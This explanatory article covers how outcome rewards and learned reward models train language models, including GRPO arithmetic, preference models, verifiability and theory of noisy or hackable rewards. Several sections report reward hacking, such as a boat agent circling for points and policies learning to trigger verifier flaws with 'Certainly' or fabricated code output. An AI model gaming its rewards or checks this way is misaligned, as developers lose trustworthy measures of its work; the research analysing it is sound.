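# Outcome rewards and learned reward models for training AI on tasks that are hard to verify

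## Two sources of reward, and what makes a task hard to verify

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Language models are first trained to predict the next word. Developers initially used reinforcement learning to make these models follow instructions, and since about 2024 have used it heavily to make them better at mathematics and programming.

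Each attempt at a task needs a score during training, which can come from measuring the result or from a judge. In mathematics or programming, a simple program can often measure success by checking whether the final answer matches the key or the code passes its tests. An essay or a research plan has no key, so developers use a judge instead, usually a second AI model that predicts what people would approve of. A pass or fail at the end carries little information, and a judge can make errors that the model being trained learns to exploit. The choice between them matters most for work such as open-ended research, where measuring the result is expensive and judging it is difficult.

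### How a score changes a language model

The model receives a prompt, such as a competition problem, and writes several complete attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) with some randomness. Researchers call the model under training the policy, since it amounts to a rule for producing outputs. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, decides whether each attempt is correct, which determines its reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens in better attempts more probable and those in worse attempts less probable. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this kind of training can go over the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on written examples goes over its data once or twice.

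How hard to push on each attempt depends on a comparison. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains an extra model, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt. It takes the attempt's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

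$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's advantage. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above the mean and the failures 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. (This standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the group size, eight, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does; dividing by seven would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.) Rarer successes get larger advantages. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65.

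Every token in a successful attempt gets the same +1.73, including the tokens in any false starts. As *VeriGate* (2026) points out, a reward for the final answer does not directly show which reasoning steps were useful.

If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward is zero and so is every difference from it. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. All eight advantages are therefore zero. GRPO also penalizes drifting from a reference copy of the model, so the weights may still move a little, but nothing moves them towards solving the problem. The same happens when all eight attempts succeed.

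This usually happens on hard problems. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) observes that most attempts at them score zero, and the group then provides limited guidance. Larger groups help but take more compute. If a policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including at least one success. The chance is about 15% with the 16 attempts per question that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used, and about 47% with the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used.

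### Judges that learn from comparisons

When no program can grade the output, developers usually start by asking people which of several answers they prefer, because people find comparing answers easier than scoring them. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare. The researchers then took a language model, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. The result was a learned reward model, which is a model trained on human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is.

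The link between numbers and comparisons is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this calculation to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates who will win. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the person's choice. That loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so most of the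 correction comes from pairs the model has scored in the wrong order.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 3 means that an answer is better than one scoring 2, but both could be bad. This suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, and *DeepSeekMath* cites the fit as an advantage of the algorithm. Disagreement among labelers is a second limit. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they considered high. A reward model fitted to such labels predicts a typical choice among people who disagree on more than a quarter of the pairs.

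An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score outputs, with no special training for the job. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt with instructions to compare two answers on qualities such as accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, and choose one or declare a tie. With a rubric reward, the LLM judge has the narrower task of checking the output against a written list of criteria, and a formula turns its findings into a score. Anyone can read and edit a rubric, but not the standard inside a learned reward model, which is spread over billions of weights.

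The methods can also be combined. The helpfulness reward model for *DeepSeek-R1* learned its preferences from an LLM judge. DeepSeek prompted an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled at random. It then averaged the verdicts and trained the reward model on the 66,000 pairs that showed a clear gap.

### Where the score comes from, and how often it comes

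A reward can be based on measurement or on judgement, and it can be given once, at the end, or along the way. All four combinations exist. Comparing "sparse" rewards with "learned" ones confuses these two distinctions, since "sparse" describes when the reward is given and "learned" describes what it is based on.

| | Score at the end | Scores along the way |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurement** | Tests run on a finished program | Points that a game awards during play; automatic checks on each step |
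| **Judgement** | A reward model grades a finished answer | A reward model grades each step of a solution |

An outcome reward is a score based on measured success at the end of an attempt. It is also a sparse reward when most attempts earn zero. A dense reward scores intermediate steps as well, or gives partial credit.

Most learned reward models belong in the bottom left. InstructGPT's reward model gave one score for the whole answer, and the episode ended there. *DeepSeekMath* says that the reward model usually scores only the last token. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats preferences between whole outputs as an extension of outcome supervision. By contrast, the learned reward model of Christiano and colleagues scored every step a simulated robot took.

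Process reward models do the same for written reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found that reward models trained on labels for each step were better at picking a correct solution out of 500 candidates than those trained on final answers. But process reward models are still judges, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that they bring back the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that measured rewards had removed. It proposes instead a program that checks each step against declared rules and needs no step labels.

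The term "outcome reward model" can be confusing because it refers to a learned model that predicts whether an answer will turn out correct. The model is trained on measured outcomes, but the reward it gives when used to train another model is a prediction and can be wrong.

Unlike a pass or fail at the end, a learned score at the end comes in fine gradations. A reward model will rarely give eight wrong answers identical scores, so the group that gave no training signal under pass or fail now produces advantages. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the differences. If a reward model gives two of the eight answers 0.31 and the other six 0.30, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, as if two had succeeded and six had failed. Training then gives a gap of 0.01 as much weight as the gap between right and wrong, whether or not it reflects a real difference between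 the answers. Measured rewards can have gradations too, since some developers give partial credit for the share of tests that a program passes.

### Three ways for a task to be hard to verify

A task is hard to verify when no check of its results is both reliable and easy to run. The phrase covers three separate problems that need different remedies.

Sometimes a true result exists but is slow or expensive to obtain. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a general population. Much machine-learning research has the same problem. Running an experiment can show whether a proposed training method improves a model, and a reward obtained this way is an execution reward. But training needs a large number of results. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run of 10,400 steps with 512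 scored attempts in each, or more than five million scores. That is feasible when each check takes a second, but not when each takes a week on a computing cluster.

Other tasks have no single right answer, and waiting won't produce a measurement. Lambert contrasts two prompts. One asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and a line of code can confirm that the answer is 77. The other asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics. Its grader has to weigh clarity against completeness, and sensible readers will weigh them differently. A task with many right answers can still be verified if a test can recognise each of them, as with programs that sort a list. A task is hard to verify when people's judgement is the only standard. Kyars puts writing in this class, calling it "extremely unverifiable" in *What is RLVR?*, the preface to a textbook on verifiable rewards.

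The third problem is that the checker may lack the expertise to judge the output. A long proof in a specialised branch of mathematics is either valid or invalid, but a contractor without the training cannot tell which. Given two proofs, the contractor may well choose the one that reads more smoothly. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* suggested future work on tasks whose outputs people cannot easily evaluate, and proposed giving evaluators tools, including AI models that human feedback could also improve.

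A faster substitute for the full experiment helps when results take too long to arrive, but not when judges disagree. A rubric or a larger panel of judges is better suited to disagreement, and work that few people can follow needs a more capable checker. A research plan can have all three problems: the experiment takes months, reviewers disagree about whether the question was worth asking, and few people can follow the argument. The reviewers' disagreement concerns what researchers call research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

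How much does verifiability matter for what AI can learn? Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and lists five properties that make it so:

- people agree on which solutions are good;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the check tracks true quality closely;
- the check can rank solutions instead of merely passing or failing them.

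Karpathy makes much the same argument in *Verifiability*. An AI system improves quickly on tasks where it can start over, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. Karpathy thinks this explains why progress is fast in mathematics and code and slower in creative or strategic work.

The argument is plausible, but part of Wei's evidence for it is weak. Wei points out that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, but also that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Benchmarks selected for being easy to check provide little evidence about tasks that are hard to check. Wei's observation that preparation can change how verifiable a task is seems more useful here. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good tests do the same for code. Somebody has to prepare these beforehand, and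 no answer key exists yet for a research question nobody has answered.

### From human preferences to verifiable rewards

For language models, the judge became prominent first. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. OpenAI applied the approach to text, with GPT-2 in 2019 and with summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. In the 2020 project, a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained with human feedback outperformed one of 12 billion that had only imitated human-written summaries. In 2022 InstructGPT extended the method to instructions of all kinds. Its three stages were imitation of human demonstrations,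 a reward model fitted to comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Tulu 3* (2024) describes instruction training followed by preference training as the standard recipe of those years.

Rewarding correct answers is close to the standard definition of reinforcement learning, and researchers tried it on language models in 2022 and 2023, but on a smaller scale than later work. In February 2024, even *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO with a learned reward model. That September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing before it answers. In November, *Tulu 3* named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* published a training recipe in January 2025. Its first model,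 R1-Zero, learned only from rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, but it used them in the full R1 model for helpfulness and safety, where it had no answer key. Other developers followed quickly, and Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. Lambert adds that these models still go through a large amount of RLHF, so verifiable rewards are used alongside learned reward models.

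### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

The score used in training, whether measured or judged, is called a proxy reward because it only stands in for a quality the designers care about. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward in ways the designers did not intend.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example. The researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that human players understand to be about finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats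 and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

The same divergence can develop during training. Early on, an agent that learns to steer and hit targets presumably also gets further round the course, so the proxy score and progress towards the true aim rise together. Past some point, the score keeps rising while progress stalls or falls, and training beyond that point is over-optimisation. Detecting it requires a second measure of quality that isn't used in training. For the boat, watching the screen was enough. For text, experimenters often use a reference judge, a stronger judge that they keep out of training and treat as the truth. OpenAI used human labellers in its summarisation work and found that optimising the policy too far against the reward model made the summaries worse.

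The boat's reward was an exact count kept by the game rather than a learned judge's score, which is a reason to doubt that measurement alone protects against hacking. A learned judge can also fail while doing what it was trained to do. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the labellers who compared summaries preferred sentences copied whole from the source, although the researchers had only asked them to make sure the summaries were accurate. The policy learned to copy, which matched the labellers' preferences but was not what the researchers wanted.

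DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, traced the boat's behaviour to the timing of the reward. Awarding points along the way makes a task easier to learn, but it can also change which behaviour scores best, and here it made circling score higher than racing. Rewarding only the finish would have removed the incentive to circle in the lagoon. But an untrained agent steers more or less at random and seldom reaches the finish, so it would rarely have earned any reward, the same problem as in the group of eight failed attempts.

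## What theory predicts for sparse, noisy and learned rewards

Pass-or-fail rewards move a policy towards solving a problem only when a group of attempts contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $n$ attempts succeed with probability $p^n$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts at a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, the chance of getting both successes and failures is about 8% when $p$ is 0.01, 57% when $p$ is 0.1 and 99% when $p$ is 0.5. It falls back to about 8% when $p$ is 0.99. Problems that the policy solves about half the time are the most useful for training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes how some developers discard groups in which every attempt gets the same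 reward. In one experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), outcome-only rewards gave no learning signal on 137 of 150 training steps.

A mixed group, with both correct and incorrect attempts, can still leave out a useful solution. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, but only 5% of its attempts use an unusual correct method. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives the chance that a group is mixed but contains no example of that method. In this case, the chance is 45% with two attempts, 71% with four, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. Training on such a group reinforces the common method, and because probabilities sum to one, the unusual method tends to become less likely. In the paper's simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it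 became concentrated on a small share of the correct answers.

### What scores at every step would save

Scoring each step removes the wait for a complete success. To find out how much that is worth, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, compared learners that see a score after every step with learners that see only the total at the end. They proved that a learner of the second kind can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's average reward after roughly

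$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts, ignoring constants and logarithms. $H$ is the number of steps, and $d$ measures how complicated the possible reward functions are. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by eight, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four.

The remaining factor, $C_{\text{cov}}$, is coverability, which measures how widely different policies can spread out over the task:

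$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu_1, \dots, \mu_H}\ \max_{h,\,\pi,\,s,\,a}\ \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

The numerator is how often policy $\pi$ reaches situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The denominator is how often a distribution fixed in advance includes that pair. Coverability is the largest ratio across all policies, with the distributions chosen to minimize it.

In a task of twenty yes-or-no choices where only the running count of yeses matters, each step has at most 40 combinations of situation and action, so coverability is at most 40. If every sequence of choices instead leads to its own situation, as it does when a model writes text, coverability is $2^{20}$, or about a million, for policies free to choose any sequence. The bound then gives no useful guarantee for a learner starting from scratch. Considering only policies close to a good pretrained model can lower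 coverability.

When coverability is modest, the guarantee for learning from outcomes alone is worse by only a factor of about $H$ than that of an established algorithm that receives every step's score. Chen and colleagues also proved that comparisons between pairs of attempts can replace numerical scores with a similar guarantee, if the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Learning from total scores alone can be much harder when the case for efficient learning rests instead on the reward function having a simple form. Chen and colleagues constructed a family of two-step tasks with known rules and a reward that depends on $d$ hidden numbers. If the learner sees a score at each step, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough. If it sees only the total, the number of attempts needed for even a rough solution grows exponentially with $d$. Going from 10 to 20 hidden numbers quadruples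 the first figure and squares the second. The total is less informative because changes in the two scores can cancel. If a better first action raises the first score by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.2, the total stays the same, but a learner that sees both scores can tell that the first improved.

Fitting a reward model to past outcomes and then using it to guide exploration, as two separate stages, can keep the learner from ever gathering the data that would correct the model. In the worst case, it needs infinitely many attempts. The algorithm with the good guarantee avoids this by fitting rewards and long-run values together and favouring optimistic estimates. It also assumes that the true functions are among the candidates it considers. Nobody trains large language models this way, so the bound describes how much information outcomes contain, and GRPO may extract much less of it.

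### Random checking errors

So far the verifier has made no mistakes. Suppose that it passes a wrong attempt with probability $f$ (a false pass) and fails a correct one with probability $m$ (a false fail). A policy with success rate $p$ then earns on average

$$(1-p)f + p(1-m) = f + p(1 - m - f)$$

The $f$ term is the same for every attempt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The remaining $1 - m - f$ is the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong attempts. With 10% false fails and 20% false passes, this difference is 0.7, so the signal is weaker but still favours correct work.

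Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how this affects training over time. Accuracy climbs towards 100% if $1 - m - f$ is positive, drifts if it is zero, and collapses if it is negative. In the positive case, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches, which they summarise as "rate, not fate". When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, the direction of learning reversed where the theory predicted.

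False fails, where the verifier rejects correct attempts, can slow training severely. In this model, the share of wrong attempts eventually shrinks as $1/t^2$ with a perfect verifier, where $t$ is training time, but only as $1/t$ with false fails. Cutting that share tenfold requires about three times as much training with a perfect verifier and ten times as much with false fails.

Checker noise weakens the training signal most on hard problems. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives rare successes large advantages. Without noise, the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts differ by 2.0 at a success rate of $p = 0.5$ and by 10.1 at $p = 0.01$. If the checker fails 10% of correct attempts and passes 20% of wrong ones, those gaps shrink to 1.4 and 1.7. The easier problem keeps 70% of its signal, but the harder one keeps only about 17%, because about 96%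 of its passes are false. A checker that seems good enough for moderate problems may therefore be of little use on problems the policy rarely solves.

Experiments also show that "rate, not fate" is too optimistic for some models. Gupta and Joshi report results from Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards on a random share of questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though the theory predicts only slower learning at that noise level, where $1 - m - f$ is 0.4.

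### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

All of this assumes that the verifier's errors are unrelated to what an attempt contains. Real verifiers' errors usually follow patterns, which a policy can learn.

If correct work still fails 10% of the time, but one kind of wrong answer always passes, that wrong answer earns 1 every time while correct work earns 0.9 on average. A policy that maximises its reward will produce the wrong answer.

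Training can end up favouring an exploit even when the average error rates look good. Suppose that half of the policy's attempts are correct and 0.5% exploit the verifier. Only 1% of wrong attempts pass, so $1 - m - f$ is still high, at 0.89. A simple model of training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{b \times \text{reward}}$, where $b$ is the amount of training, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Accuracy first rises from 50% to about 98%, as ordinary wrong answers become rare. The exploit's average reward is only 0.1 higher than that of correct work, so its share grows slowly, but the two are equally likely at $b \approx 46$, and by $b = 100$ accuracy is below 1%. If the verifier never failed correct work, correct work and the exploit would both earn a reward of 1, and accuracy would level off at 99%.

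*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) produced such outcomes on purpose. It trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked perfectly, and then corrupted the check. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When the check passed any output containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and kept most of its arithmetic, but accuracy stalled below the level reached with a correct check. When the check passed any output containing "python", the model learned to write code followed by an arbitrary number presented as the code's output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

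They explain the difference by conditional advantage, their term for the average true advantage of the attempts that contain the trigger. A common trigger found mostly in bad attempts leads to collapse. A trigger found mostly in good attempts leads to a plateau, even if it is rare at first, because it spreads as training reinforces correct work. A rare trigger found mostly in bad attempts tends to fade before it can do damage. In another test, a verifier that accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, although its initial error rate was lower.

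False fails that follow a pattern were much less dangerous, because a policy can raise its score by avoiding them while still answering correctly. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer it classified as English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Faults planted for an experiment are easier to exploit than many natural ones, so these results show what can happen more than how often it happens. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a real set of programming tests that was too lenient. On average, wrong programs did not become more common, which is what Rad and colleagues' theory predicts when $1 - m - f$ is positive. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. This reward was concentrated on particular tasks, so it does not show up in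 an average over all tasks.

### Training on a learned proxy

A learned reward model gives graded scores, so its mistakes can't be classified as false passes or false fails. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) derives a more general condition under which training on a proxy reward raises the true reward.

Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to some prompt, and $R(y)$ for the answer's true reward. The average true reward is the sum of $\pi(y)R(y)$ over all answers. Now suppose that a small training step changes each probability in proportion to the answer's proxy advantage, $A_{\text{proxy}}(y)$, which is its proxy score minus the policy's average proxy score:

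$$\Delta \pi(y) \approx \eta\, \pi(y)\, A_{\text{proxy}}(y)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Multiplying each change by the answer's true reward and adding up gives

$$\Delta(\text{true reward}) \approx \eta \sum_y \pi(y)\, A_{\text{proxy}}(y)\, R(y)$$

Since the proxy advantages average to zero, this sum is the covariance between proxy score and true reward across the policy's own outputs. True reward rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative. True reward can therefore rise even if the proxy makes many mistakes, as long as the answers it scores above average are better on the whole.

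The condition covers only one small step, which changes the policy's outputs and may therefore change the correlation. An example with five possible answers shows this. Their proxy scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their true scores are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 1. The proxy ranks the first four correctly but badly overrates the fifth. If the policy starts by choosing each of the five with equal probability, its average true score is 2.6 and the correlation is positive, at about 0.39. Repeating the small step many times gives the weighting from the exploit example, $e^{b \times \text{proxy score}}$.

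| Amount of training, $b$ | Average proxy score | Average true score | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.4 | −0.94 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 1.6 | −0.59 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 1.2 | −0.24 |

The average true score peaks at about 2.8, just before $b = 0.4$, where the covariance reaches zero. It then falls towards 1, the true score of the answer that the proxy scores highest. The average proxy score rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the decline. This is a small example of over-optimisation, and it happens even though the proxy never changes. Training removes the poor answers on which the proxy and the true score agree, leaving mainly the comparison that the proxy gets wrong.

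One defence is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy under the usual form of that penalty has the same exponential weighting, with $b$ equal to one divided by the penalty's strength. A strength of 2.5 would set $b$ to 0.4, where this example peaks. But choosing the right strength requires some knowledge of the true scores, which the developer lacks.

In Ye and Benton's experiments, true reward sometimes rose when the correlation was positive, but not always, and the correlation declined as training went on.

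### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Could a designer avoid the turn altogether by finding a safe proxy? Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that if the policy may choose at random in any proportions, two reward functions meet this standard only when one of them is constant. (A trivial exception is a pair that ranks all policies identically, such as a reward and its double.)

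This standard is hard to meet, even for a proxy that ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true scores of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1 on both measures. Switching to a policy that gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst 60% raises the average proxy score to 1.2 but lowers the average true score to 0.8. The proxy's extra point for the best answer breaks the guarantee, because average reward depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

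If a policy must always give the same answer, only the order in which the proxy ranks the answers matters, and this proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues found that useful unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist for deterministic policies like this, and for any finite set of random ones. Language models sample their outputs, and training can adjust the probabilities almost continuously, so neither exception offers much reassurance.

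The theorem shows that a harmful move exists, but not that training will make it. In the three-answer example, a policy trained for long enough on the proxy ends up always giving the best answer. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of hacking closer to practical concerns. Under this definition, hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with true reward on a starting policy's behaviour, but optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than that policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If the starting policy chooses at random, optimising the three-answer proxy does not count as hacking under the newer definition, but optimising the five-answer proxy does, because true reward falls from 2.6 to near 1.

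### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Developers usually rate reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that they rank correctly. But a model can rank every pair correctly and still have low reward variance, meaning that it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the current policy is likely to produce. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that such a model trains the policy slowly. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold.

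A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve it, while some almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate model works quickly because it scores one good answer much higher than everything else, though it ranks the rest wrongly. Since variance depends on which answers the policy is likely to give, the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another.

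Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong reward model as the ground truth. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order, and trained five ordinary reward models for comparison. The perfectly accurate model had a variance of 0.11. The ordinary ones had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly, yet the policy improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate model. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The exact sizes of these correlations mean little because they come from a handful of reward models, one of them built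 to demonstrate the effect.

For the first few passes, training on some of the ordinary reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, their gains levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. High reward variance speeds up training but does not protect against reward hacking.

This result doesn't directly apply to GRPO, because the theorem concerns raw scores and GRPO rescales them within each group. Rescaling would restore much of the lost speed if the judge were noiseless, but it would also magnify any noise in the judge's scores.

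### When partial credit slows learning

Graded scores can also hold training back by rewarding mediocre work. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the standard algorithm, which pushes on each answer by its advantage multiplied by its current probability. Suppose an excellent answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and everything else earns −1. The mediocre answer gets a push about 89 times as strong. The policy soon gives that answer almost every time, which leaves little variation to learn from.

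Shang and colleagues proved that this stall can last arbitrarily long, and that an error in the proxy can shorten it by giving the mediocre answer a low score. They distinguish such beneficial errors from harmful ones and from benign ones, such as a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives.

The finding weakens the case for dense rewards. In one experiment, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, where a constraint might be to start the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. They also found cases where partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so the better scheme depends on the policy. An all-or-nothing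 reward is attractive only if the policy already succeeds sometimes, so the mixed-group formula applies here too.

### What the models leave out

Ye and Benton's simplified derivation assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability independently. Razin and colleagues' theorem on accurate but slow reward models makes a similar assumption. But in a neural network all answers share weights, so reinforcing one also changes the probability of others like it. Shang and colleagues show that progress on the mediocre answer can help the excellent one, or vice versa, if the network represents them similarly, but that the policy may never reach the excellent answer if the network represents them as opposites.

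The theory also mostly uses exact averages, while developers have only samples. Ye and Benton needed about a thousand graded outputs to measure the correlation between proxy and truth reliably. Suppose the overrated fifth answer began with a probability of one in a million, and the other four shared the rest equally. A thousand samples would almost certainly not include it, and the measured correlation would be 1. Training would raise the true average from 3 to nearly 6 before the fifth answer took over, at around $b = 12$. Early stopping thus leaves much more room for error when the exploit is rare at the start, but samples taken beforehand would not show that training needed a limit.

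The noise calculations assume fixed error rates, but the answers the verifier checks change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. With strong models, its false-pass rate $f$ was therefore 0.83, so $1 - m - f$ is negative if the verifier rejects more than 17% of correct answers. The same verifier rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

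## Training comparisons on problems with known answers

Mathematics problems with answer keys allow a direct test of these predictions. Researchers can train copies of one model on different rewards, then use the answer keys to count how many new problems each copy solves. A wrong answer is counted as wrong even if a reward model gives it a high score.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) is an early comparison of this kind. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found a mistake in the written reasoning.

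One copy of the model learned from final answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. Another copy imitated human-written solutions that showed every step. When each copy gave its most common answer out of 96, final-answer error was similar, at 23.5% for the copy trained on answers and 22.3% for the one that imitated full solutions. But trace error was 19.8% for the first and 11.4% for the second. In one case, the answer-trained model worked out that someone uses six face masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the figure to get 12, which is the right answer for two days, so a check of the final answer passes this solution.

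Training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the answer key directly. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end correctly. They then fine-tuned the policy on whichever of the 96 solutions this model scored highest, instead of on all the solutions with the right answer. Final-answer error fell from 16.6% to 13.8%, and trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. (In both cases a reward model also helped choose the answer at test time.)

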